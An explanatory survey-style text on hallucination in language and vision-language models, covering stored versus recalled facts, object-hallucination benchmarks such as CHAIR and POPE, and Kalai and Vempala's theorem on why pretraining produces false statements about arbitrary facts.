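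Calderon and colleagues investigated whether models answer wrongly because they haven't stored a fact or because they can't recall it. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it continue the text or answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses were right on either task. They counted the model as knowing the fact if it passed four questions without that text, two in the original direction and two reversed.

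The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they answered immediately. Recall was worse for rare facts, even though the models had stored most of them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones.

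The definitions of storage and knowledge both widen the gap between these numbers. The storage test is lenient because about 100 words of context may help a model work out an answer it never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The knowledge test is strict because a model that misses one of four questions gets no credit for the other three. The gap is probably real, but its size depends on these definitions.

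When the reasoning models wrote out some reasoning before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but far fewer of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning also narrowed GPT-5's gap between forward and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than forward ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but can't always produce it. I find this plausible but not settled, since a model can sometimes pick the right option by eliminating the others.

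Rephrasing a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of their 104 comparisons, and Mallen and colleagues also found that PopQA results were fairly robust to the choice of question template. Wording could still matter for individual questions, because these results are for whole sets, where the correct answers gained by rewording can offset those lost.

*Inside-Out*, which compared models' internal rankings of answers with their output, gives a precise meaning to "hidden" knowledge. For any method of scoring answers, the model's knowledge of a question is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the method ranks correctly:

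K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The external methods score an answer by the probability that the model generates it, or that the model replies "True" when asked to check it. The internal method uses a simple classifier, trained on other questions, to estimate from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Knowledge is hidden if the internal method gives a higher average K than the best external one.

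One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, so K = 0.375, while the classifier ranked all eight correctly, so K = 1.

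For 9% of the roughly 1,700 questions, the correct answer ranked first internally but never appeared in 1,000 attempts. The gap between internal and external knowledge ranged from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma. A classifier could also do quite well here just by spotting bad guesses, and the study covers only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Still, it shows that a wrong answer, even one repeated a thousand times, is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

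### Four classes of known and unknown

These results make a single line between known and unknown look too simple. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, which defined the outward and parametric boundaries, also sorts knowledge into classes. For a given fact, let q be a way of asking about it, a the correct answer and P(a | q) the probability that the model gives that answer. Choose a threshold ε. The four classes are then:

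| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known however one asks | P(a \| q) > ε for every wording tested | The model gives Florence as Dante's birthplace in every test |
| Known only under some wordings | P(a \| q) > ε for at least one possible wording, but not for every wording tested | The model names Oasis only after reading the start of an article about the band |
| Unknown to this model | P(a \| q) ≤ ε for every possible wording, though people know the answer | The year a village museum opened, which its archive records |
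| Unknown to everyone | No human knows the answer | What Dante ate on his tenth birthday |

Researchers call the first two classes prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive knowledge. In practice, the second and third classes are the hardest to tell apart, because nobody can try every wording and a longer prompt can supply clues to a fact as well as ask for it.

If a model splits the probability of a right answer between two names, such as "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", each may fall below the threshold ε even though together they exceed it. *Inside-Out* therefore counts different names for the correct answer as correct.

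### Five ways to ask for something the model lacks

A model may not know a fact, such as the museum's opening year, because it appears too rarely in the training data. More training on documents that contain the fact would help. For events after the training data ends, repeating the old data would not help. The model may also assign high probability to an older answer, as did the model that named Tokyo as host of the latest Olympics.

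Some facts were never written down. If a bookbinder's niece remembers where her aunt was born but nobody recorded it, no search of documents will find the answer. Private facts, such as a patient's diagnosis, may be recorded but missing from both the training data and search engine results. In the survey's scheme, both kinds are unknown to the model rather than unknown to everyone, since someone knows them.

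A question with a false premise, such as "In what year did Dante move to New York?", causes a different problem. No year can serve as the correct answer a, so the formal definition doesn't apply. The model may know everything it needs to reject the question, including when Dante lived, but the wording makes a year a likely continuation, just as "She was born in" makes a town likely. GPT-4o accepted a false premise of this sort when it described invented animals as real in the tests by Bang and colleagues.

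Supplying a document can fix errors about rare facts, and about recent facts if the document is recent enough. Mallen and colleagues found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters, given one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph, beat GPT-3 without retrieval on PopQA's least popular questions. The model has to abstain when nobody wrote the fact down, and it should point out the false premise when a question contains one.

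### Locating the edge in current models

Wang and Lu tried to find the edge of a model's knowledge automatically. A program sends the model a series of questions and measures the entropy of each response, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. The program earns a reward when entropy changes sharply from one question to the next, on the theory that such a change marks the edge.

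They also checked entropy against three sets of questions that people had labelled as answerable or unanswerable. It beat seven other confidence measures on a combined score but missed between 22% and 44% of the unanswerable questions. The models they studied were small and already old, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work on the best systems of 2026.

Researchers disagree about what mainly limits those systems. Calderon and colleagues say that frontier models have stored nearly all the facts in their test, so the next gains should come from better recall. Bojie Li maintains that storage, which depends on model size, is still a limit. I think the choice of facts explains most of the disagreement. Calderon and colleagues drew theirs from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training. Li's harder questions include some about computer scientists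 with only 10 to 50 citations, and even the leading models answered just 22% to 28% of the most obscure questions correctly, including some lucky guesses. Li also scores only the final answer, so the results don't distinguish facts that a model stored but didn't recall from facts it never stored.

Li found that among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test that relies more on reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Developers have evidently learned to make models of the same size reason much better, but not to make them recall many more rare facts.

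A serious limitation of this test is that a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Some newer models decline to answer far more often. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% and the later Opus 4.8 only 61.9%, a drop that Li attributes mainly to refusals rather than lost knowledge. If newer open models have also become more cautious, the flat trend could hide some real improvement.

A model can also know some facts about an entity but not others. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got names right 73% of the time and founding or opening years 47% of the time. For the most obscure entities, the two figures were close, at 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few of them include the year it opened. This fits the 2022 finding by Kandpal and colleagues that pages about a subject don't help a model answer a question unless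 they also contain the answer.

Li gives the example of a Chinese university's annual hacking contest. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real titles from the 2023 contest. Years are especially easy to make up, because almost any plausible four-digit number could be the answer. On some sets of founding-year questions, models gave a wrong year 37% to 47% of the time, but they gave a wrong capital less than 1% of the time.

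## Objects that are not in the picture: Flamingo, MiniGPT-4 and the first tests (2018–2023)

When a captioning model mentions a bench that is not in the photograph, it contradicts the image it was given, whereas a language model that makes up the year a bridge opened usually has nothing in its input to contradict it. Researchers began counting these captioning errors in 2018, when captioning systems were still small. In 2023 they had to rethink how they counted them, because large language models were now writing the captions.

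### A bench that was not there

The term "object hallucination" comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), which compared the captioning systems of the time. These were recurrent networks that wrote one sentence about a photograph, word by word. One system wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a photograph with no bench in it. Another wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to captions written by people, and the accurate one scored 0.54.

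Rohrbach and colleagues therefore designed a score that compares the caption with the contents of the image. They called it CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, and it has two versions:

CHAIR_i = (hallucinated objects) / (all objects mentioned)

CHAIR_s = (captions with a hallucinated object) / (all captions)

Suppose a caption reads "A man at a dining table with a laptop, a cup and a cat", but the photograph shows no cup or cat. Two of the five named objects are absent, so CHAIR_i is 2/5, or 40%. CHAIR_s is 100%, because the only caption contains an error. If we add three more captions that each name three objects, all of them present, CHAIR_i falls to 2/14, about 14%, and CHAIR_s falls to 1/4, or 25%. CHAIR_s would be the same if the cat were the only absent object named in the first caption.

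To determine what is in an image, the researchers used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined every object of 80 kinds. Software converts the words of a caption into these kinds, so that "player" counts as a person and "hot dog" does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if an annotator outlined it or a human caption mentions it. The researchers used human captions as well as outlines because people often call a coffee table a "table", but MSCOCO outlines only dining tables. Human captions alone would miss much of what is visible. CHAIR does not count any object outside the 80 kinds.

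Depending on the system, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions named an absent object. Most systems did worse when the test photographs combined objects that had not appeared together in the training captions. For one system, the share of captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

The researchers also looked at systems that were trained further to raise their CIDEr scores directly. Three of the five hallucinated more afterwards. In the worst case, CIDEr rose by 9%, while the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

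### Tables, sinks and forks

Furniture made up 20% to 50% of the hallucinated objects, and the dining table was the most common one in every system but one. The words "sitting" and "top" often preceded it, as in people sitting at a table or luggage on top of one. The word "kitchen" often preceded a hallucinated sink. Some hallucinations went with real objects, such as a laptop with a cat. Hallucinated objects tended to come late in the sentence, on average as the sixth word of nine.

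This seems to come from a language prior, meaning what a model expects from the text alone. To check, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the earlier words alone. A captioning system had written "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. The image model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork".

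They then removed components from one captioning system, one at a time. The versions that hallucinated more made errors that agreed with the language model, while those that hallucinated less made errors that agreed with the image model. During training, one system's errors agreed with the language model at first and with the image model later. The networks that Zucchet and colleagues trained also learned general patterns before particular facts.

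Naming an absent object can also affect the rest of the sentence. When the researchers blocked one system from naming absent objects, the words that followed changed 47.3% of the time. In some cases, one hallucination led to another, such as a cat followed by a chair.

### How Flamingo takes in an image

The systems of 2018 were small networks built to write captions. Newer vision-language models start from a language model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and their developers add a way for images to affect its predictions. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, described an influential design from DeepMind. Flamingo accepts text with images or videos placed anywhere in it, and it still generates one token at a time:

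p(y | x) = Π_l p(y_l | y_<l, x_≤l)

Here y_l is the token at position l, y_<l is all the text before it, and x_≤l is all the images before it. The only difference from an ordinary language model is the x. An image affects this probability through four steps:

1. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe its parts. DeepMind had pretrained the encoder to give a picture and its own caption similar vectors, and a picture and someone else's caption dissimilar ones.
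2. A small network called the Perceiver Resampler condenses these vectors, however many there are, into exactly 64. It has 64 learned queries. The network compares each query with all the image vectors and takes a weighted average, in which the vectors that match the query best count most. This operation is called attention.
3. New layers, which DeepMind inserted between the existing layers of the language model, bring in the image. They perform cross-attention, in which the queries come from the text and the averages are over the 64 image vectors. Each text token attends directly only to the most recent image.
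4. A gate sets how much of the result gets through. If h is the vector for a text token and A(h, v) is the result of its attention to the image vectors v, the layer passes on h + tanh(α) · A(h, v), where α is a number that the model learns. A second gated step then processes the result further.

Training begins with α at 0, and tanh(0) is 0, so at first Flamingo gives exactly the output the language model would have given without any picture. The image gains influence only as training moves the gates away from zero. In a version with 3 billion parameters, the gates moved quickly in every layer that the researchers plotted.

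DeepMind froze the weights of the image encoder and the language model. It trained only the resampler and the new gated layers, because a language model tends to forget its earlier training when it learns a new task. In the smallest Flamingo, training the language model too lowered an overall score from 70.7 to 62.7. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats Flamingo as the example of a general template in which developers freeze a large language model and add trained adapters for images.

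Flamingo's training data came from the web, where pictures and text were only loosely matched. On a page with several pictures, nobody had recorded whether a sentence described the picture before it or the one after it, so the researchers chose at random for each page. On some pages, Flamingo therefore had to predict "This is my cat!" from a picture of a dog. Choosing at random worked slightly better than always using the previous picture or always using the next one.

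### MiniGPT-4 and its single trained layer

A year later, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology built *MiniGPT-4*, a much simpler model with no layers added inside the language model. They relied on the fact that a language model first converts every token into a vector, so it can also accept vectors that match no word.

MiniGPT-4 uses the image encoder and Q-Former from an earlier model, BLIP-2. The Q-Former is a module that condenses the encoder's output, much as Flamingo's resampler does. A single linear layer then converts each resulting vector z into a vector u = Wz + b, which is the right size for Vicuna, an open chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. These vectors go into the prompt before the user's instruction, and Vicuna processes them together with the words. Zhu and colleagues trained only W and b.

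| | Flamingo (largest version) | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Image encoder (435 million parameters) and the Chinchilla language model (70 billion) | Image encoder, Q-Former and Vicuna |
| Trained | Resampler (194 million) and 12 gated layers (10 billion) | One linear layer |
| Data | 43 million web pages, 2.1 billion image–text pairs and 27 million video–text pairs | About 5 million image–text pairs, then about 3,500 detailed descriptions |
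| Time | 15 days on 1,536 chips | About 10 hours on 4 chips, then 7 minutes on 1 |

The table understates the training data behind MiniGPT-4, because its image components came from BLIP-2, which had been trained on 129 million pairs. Still, none of the other connections the researchers tried between the image encoder and Vicuna was clearly better than the single layer. On one set of questions about images, replacing that layer with three lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 49.7%, and training the Q-Former along with the single layer lowered it to 52.1%. Accuracy rose to 67.2%, however, when they also fine-tuned Vicuna and added training data from question-answering sets.

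After the first stage of training, about a third of MiniGPT-4's detailed descriptions failed, typically with repeated words and broken sentences. Zhu and colleagues had the model describe 5,000 images at length, asked ChatGPT to tidy up the text, and then checked every description by hand. They kept about 3,500 and trained the model on those, after which 2% of its descriptions failed. ChatGPT worked from the text alone and had instructions to fix problems such as repetition, so the human checkers had to catch objects that were not in the picture.

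### Longer descriptions, more false objects

Neither paper was mainly about hallucination. Alayrac and colleagues did not measure how often Flamingo hallucinated, but they suspected that the language model's priors "may play a role in occasional hallucinations and ungrounded guesses". In their question-answering examples, Flamingo sometimes gave an answer that was likely given the text but wrong given the image. A person could deliberately provoke the same error by asking an irrelevant question. More often, Flamingo guessed at something that could not be determined from the input. That is closer to a language model naming Ilse Varnhout's birthplace than to a captioning model adding a bench, because the picture doesn't contain the answer.

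Zhu and colleagues measured hallucination in MiniGPT-4. In their example, it described white tablecloths in a picture that had none. When they asked for a description in fewer than 20 words, it wrote 28.8 words on average, and 7.2% of the objects it mentioned were absent from the picture. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it averaged 175 words, and 9.6% of the objects were absent. BLIP-2 averaged 6.5 words, and 1.3% of its objects were absent.

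The BLIP-2 figure is hard to compare with the others because that model uses a different language model and also tends to write briefly. The two MiniGPT-4 figures are a fairer test of the effect of length. CHAIR_i is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, so it would have stayed the same if the extra sentences were as reliable as the first ones, but it rose by a third. If longer descriptions mention more objects, the number of false objects per description must have risen by more than that. Rohrbach and colleagues had found no obvious link between length and hallucination, but they compared different systems that all wrote short sentences.

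Short captions also leave things out. ChatGPT compared the models' captions with ones written by people, and judged that MiniGPT-4 covered all the objects and relationships 66.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for BLIP-2. CHAIR does not measure coverage, so a model can get a perfect score by naming only one obvious object. CHAIR would also have missed the tablecloths, which are not among MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object.

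### From captions to yes-or-no questions

Yifan Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran CHAIR on five new models, including MiniGPT-4, and found that the result depended heavily on the wording of the request. They gave each model two requests with nearly the same meaning, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the first, 9.5% of MiniGPT-4's captions named an absent object, and with the second, 31.5% did. The average length rose from 24.7 to 116.2 words. For mPLUG-Owl, the share of captions naming an absent object rose from 25.4% to 76.8%.

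Rewording the request could even change which model scored better. LLaVA had a lower CHAIR_i than MultiModal-GPT with the first wording (10.5% against 11.1%) but a higher one with the second (18.8% against 18.2%). CHAIR also relies on hand-written rules to find objects in a caption, and nobody had adapted these rules to the new models' long, varied descriptions.

Li and colleagues proposed a test that avoids captions. In POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, each question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?" and the model answers yes or no. They took 500 MSCOCO images, each with more than three annotated objects, and asked six questions about each. Three were about objects in the image and three about objects that were absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways:

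- In the random setting, they drew them at random from the objects not in the image.
- In the popular setting, they used the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection but missing from this image.
- In the adversarial setting, they used the missing objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image. For a photograph of a desk with a laptop and a keyboard, the question might be about a mouse.

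The table gives the results in percentages. The last column shows the share of absent objects that a model marked as present. The paper does not list this figure, but it can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of present objects that the model correctly marked as present.

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, popular | Accuracy, adversarial | F1, adversarial | "Yes" answers, adversarial | "Yes" to absent objects, adversarial |
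|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 81.4 | 74.4 | 78.5 | 69.0 | 45 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 50 |
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 99.1 | 98 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 66.8 | 98.7 | 98 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100 |

MiniGPT-4 ranked second. It answered yes for 27% of the absent objects in the random setting, 46% in the popular setting and 50% in the adversarial setting, so the choice of object made a large difference. The three lowest-ranked models answered yes to nearly every question.

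### Why a constant "yes" gets an F1 of 67%

Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main measure. It combines precision, which is the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, which is the share of present objects that get a "yes":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each setting has 3,000 questions, and the right answer to half of them is "yes". A model that always answers "yes" therefore has an accuracy and a precision of 0.5. Its recall is 1 because it never misses an object, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.667. MultiModal-GPT gets the same F1 score in two of the three settings.

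So an F1 of 67% on POPE can mean that a model isn't using the image at all. A coin toss gets an F1 of 50%. A model that always says "no" gets 0, although its accuracy is 50% and it never hallucinates an object.

The main measure therefore favours models that lean towards "yes", which is strange for a test of hallucination. A cautious model that never accepts an absent object but misses 40% of the present ones would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, giving an F1 of 75%. InstructBLIP scored higher, at 78.5% in the adversarial setting, even though it accepted 45% of the absent objects. Accuracy would rank the cautious model first, with 80% against 74.4%.

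The bias also weakens the paper's evidence that POPE is stable. The researchers asked LLaVA the questions in four wordings, and its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while its CHAIR_i ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% over four caption requests. But LLaVA said yes to at least 95% of questions in the standard wording. If it did so in the other wordings too, its F1 had to stay near 67% however unstable its few remaining answers were. A model with more balanced answers would have tested this better.

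The POPE paper tested whether the answers of the two more balanced models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, agreed with their captions. MiniGPT-4's captions had mentioned only 5 of the 1,445 objects to which it answered "no". It answered "yes" to 961 of the 1,034 objects it had mentioned. InstructBLIP's answers never contradicted its captions. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but the result suggests that POPE detects much the same errors that appear in captions.

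Scores on POPE did not track general ability. On a version built from another set of images, MiniGPT-4 had a higher F1 than LLaVA (72.5% against 66.6%) but did worse at answering open questions about the images (38.7% against 50.5%). Li and colleagues thought this might be because MiniGPT-4 was trained only on image descriptions, while LLaVA's training included complex questions.

### Common objects and usual companions

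Before they designed POPE, Li and colleagues looked at which objects the models added to their captions. They expected a model to often hallucinate objects that are common in its visual instructions, the examples used to teach it to respond to requests about images. They also expected it to hallucinate objects that usually appear alongside something in the picture.

They measured both patterns with a hit ratio. For each image, they calculated the share of hallucinated objects that were among the ten most frequent kinds in MSCOCO, then averaged over the images. Across four models the ratio was between 42% and 55%, although those ten are only an eighth of the dataset's 80 kinds. For pictures of dining tables, they did the same with the ten kinds that most often appear with a dining table, and the ratio was between 56% and 66%. The lower accuracy in the popular and adversarial settings is further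 evidence of both patterns.

The link to the training instructions is less certain. Li and colleagues used an object's frequency in MSCOCO to estimate its frequency in the instructions, because developers had built most of the instruction sets from MSCOCO. But the descriptions used to train MiniGPT-4 came from a different collection, Conceptual Captions, and its hit ratios were 46% and 56%, similar to the other models' ratios. Objects that are common in MSCOCO are probably common in photographs and writing generally. The correlation shows that the models tend to name likely objects, but not which stage of training is responsible. Rohrbach and colleagues had found captions that mentioned absent dining tables and kitchen sinks years before anyone trained models on such visual instructions.

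InstructBLIP hallucinated least on CHAIR. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because its instructions were short and came from a wide variety of public datasets, whereas most of the other models used longer instructions written by language models. That may be right, but InstructBLIP's captions were only about eight words long, and it still answered yes to almost half of POPE's questions about absent objects.

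### The tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both tests, mostly to compare methods for reducing hallucination. POPE normally has 9,000 questions, 3,000 in each setting (*ESC*, 2026). The best method in *SAKED* (2026) reached an average F1 of 0.85. Always answering "yes" scores only 0.67, so the test can still identify a model that is ignoring the image. It is much less reliable for ranking good models, because some answers in its key are wrong.

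*RePOPE* (2025) re-annotated the images and found label errors that were unevenly distributed over the three settings. Correcting them noticeably changed the ranking of models. The corrected version also drops ambiguous questions, about 9% of the original test, leaving 2,774 questions in the random setting, 2,727 in the popular setting and 2,684 in the adversarial setting.

Many apparent hallucinations disappear with these corrections. *SpecLook* (2026) tests a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image and examines the rest more closely. The original key marked 234 of the single-view answers wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, and 56 were still errors, which made 98% of the single-view answers correct. The system chose which questions to answer this way, so this isn't its accuracy on the whole test,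 but it suggests that the easier questions leave little room for improvement.

On the adversarial questions, the system beat a rival method by 1.3 points with the old labels and by 1.6 or 1.8 points with the new ones, depending on the underlying model. Better labels can make a real difference between methods easier to see, but they also make scores from different papers harder to compare, because not all researchers use them. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses an extended POPE of 27,000 questions from three image collections, with the corrected labels for the MSCOCO part, while other researchers keep the original labels.

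CHAIR has become more standardised. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) follows what it calls standard protocols, with one fixed request for a detailed description and a limit of 512 tokens. This removes differences caused by the wording of the request, but a model can still get a better score by writing less, and two models given the same request can write very different amounts. When Li and colleagues asked for a brief description, InstructBLIP averaged 7.5 words and MiniGPT-4 averaged 116.

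## Why pretraining on true text still produces false statements (2023–2026)

Anyone can check a caption against its photograph, but a language model asked for a stranger's birthday has nothing comparable to work from. It often supplies a date anyway, as DeepSeek-V3 did three times for Adam Kalai. Kalai and colleagues also asked three models for the title of his doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). GPT-4o got the university right but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year as 2002. DeepSeek-R1 gave a different wrong title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, while Llama 4 Scout gave another and placed it at MIT in 2007.

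Newer models make the same kind of error. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three models in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund whose initials are not PGGB.

The web contains many falsehoods, but it probably didn't contain three wrong titles for one computer scientist's dissertation. Kalai and Santosh Vempala have argued since 2023 that pretraining would lead to such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. They first made the case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. With Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, they then extended it to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know", in a preprint of September 2025 and a 2026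 article in *Nature*. (The same article argues that the way developers grade models rewards guessing, but that concerns what happens after pretraining.)

### Facts with no pattern

Kalai and Vempala illustrate the problem with an invented post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is useful. But if a program strings likely words together into a whole post about someone's lunch, the post will almost certainly be false, because likely words can describe countless lunches that never happened.

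Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if no rule lets anyone work out from other text whether it is true. Systematic facts can be worked out from a rule. For example, a model that has learned from examples how to compare numbers can correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about systematic facts.

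Proving that a pretrained model must make errors about arbitrary facts is hard because some models never state a falsehood. A model could always answer "I don't know" or only recite its error-free training text, but it would then be terrible at predicting new text, which is the purpose of pretraining. A model that matched the true distribution of text perfectly would also avoid errors, but it would need an impossibly large amount of data. The proof therefore has to account for how well the model predicts text.

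### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues start with recognising true statements, a task that seems easier than writing them. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier labels one statement at a time as valid or as an error. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the theory assumes contains no errors. The other half are drawn uniformly at random from E.

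A language model can serve as the classifier because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then prove that, for any language model,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms are:

- err is the probability that the model generates a false statement.
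- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. It concerns the statements that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and it is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of real text.

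The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can be wrong. One is to accept a false statement. Such a statement has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

It may also reject a true statement because the model gives that statement too little probability. If δ is zero, low-probability statements make up the same share of the model's output as of real text. The true ones make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. False statements make up the rest of the low-probability share.

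An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the text consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all equally common, and a model has learned 800 of the birthdays but has never seen the other 200. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model could treat the 200 unknown people in several ways:

| What the model does for the 200 unknown people | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
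|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates | 0.10 | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Always gives one particular wrong date for each person | 0.10 | 0.2 | Below zero | 20% |
| Says "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.2 | Below zero | 0% |

The bound is almost exact for the model that spreads its probability evenly. It gives no information about the other two, although one of them states a falsehood a fifth of the time and the other never does. A model can avoid these errors only if it is miscalibrated, but a miscalibrated model can still make them.

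### Why δ is small after pretraining

If δ is not zero, a simple adjustment would lower the pretraining loss. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 70% of real text but only 60% of the model's output. Multiplying their probabilities by a number s slightly greater than 1, then rescaling all probabilities to total 1, would improve the model's predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the loss at s = 1. If the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment, that steepness is zero at a minimum of the loss, so δ is zero too.

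This is a weak form of calibration, so the theorem requires very little of a base model. Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy at many levels of confidence, whereas δ compares only two totals. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything.

The argument has a gap because it concerns the loss on fresh text from the same source, while training reduces the loss on a fixed collection. A model that goes through a small collection many times might just reproduce it, and δ could then be large. This is less of a concern for models that process most of their training text only a few times.

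OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But Kalai and Vempala note that choosing between four letters differs from generating text, so this result supports their calibration assumption only indirectly.

### Estimating what the training text leaves out

If a birthday never appears in the training text, a classifier can only guess whether a given date is right. The error rate therefore depends on how much of the source's text concerns facts that the training sample missed. Nobody can measure this share directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next item will be new as the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

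Suppose a sample contains ten birthday statements: five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and two about obscure people who appear once each. The estimated chance that the next statement will be about someone new is 2/10, or 20%. This is because if we remove one of the ten statements at random, the person it describes will be missing from the other nine only if that person appeared once, which is true of two statements in ten.

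The 2023 paper calls facts that appear once "monofacts", and the later versions call them "singletons". More precisely, a question is a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once, not counting "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the number of training examples.

A model could memorise every singleton and still make errors at about the singleton rate, because the number of singletons indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data. Real models also fail to learn many facts that appear only a few times, as Kandpal and colleagues found, so their error rates could be well above the theorem's minimum.

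### The arbitrary-facts theorem

The theorem applies to an idealised world in which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of equally likely possibilities and independently of the answers to other questions. The training text gives the correct answer some of the time and says "I don't know" the rest of the time. With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training a model on N examples then leads to

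err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats answers missing from the training data as if they were picked at random after training, since the model's output cannot depend on them. Whatever labels the model assigns in the Is-It-Valid test, those for the unseen questions will therefore be wrong half the time on average. Twice err_iiv is then at least about the share of text that concerns unseen facts, which sr estimates. The √N term allows for random variation in both the estimate and the choice of answers.

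Suppose there are 100 million training statements about birthdays, 20% of them are singletons, and each person has 364 wrong dates. The theorem gives

0.2 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 − δ ≈ 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ

A calibrated base model would therefore state a false birthday at least 18% of the time. The bound can't be much higher, because the supplement describes a calibrated model that, with the same numbers, would be wrong at most about 20.1% of the time. That model memorises every answer it sees. For unseen questions, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

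The theorem gives no information when N, the number of training statements, is small. With 20% singletons, the bound is below zero when N is less than about 330,000, and when N is less than about 8,000 it is below zero even if every statement is a singleton. This is a limitation of the proof, since a model trained on 5,000 birthdays has no better way to work out a missing one than a model trained on more.

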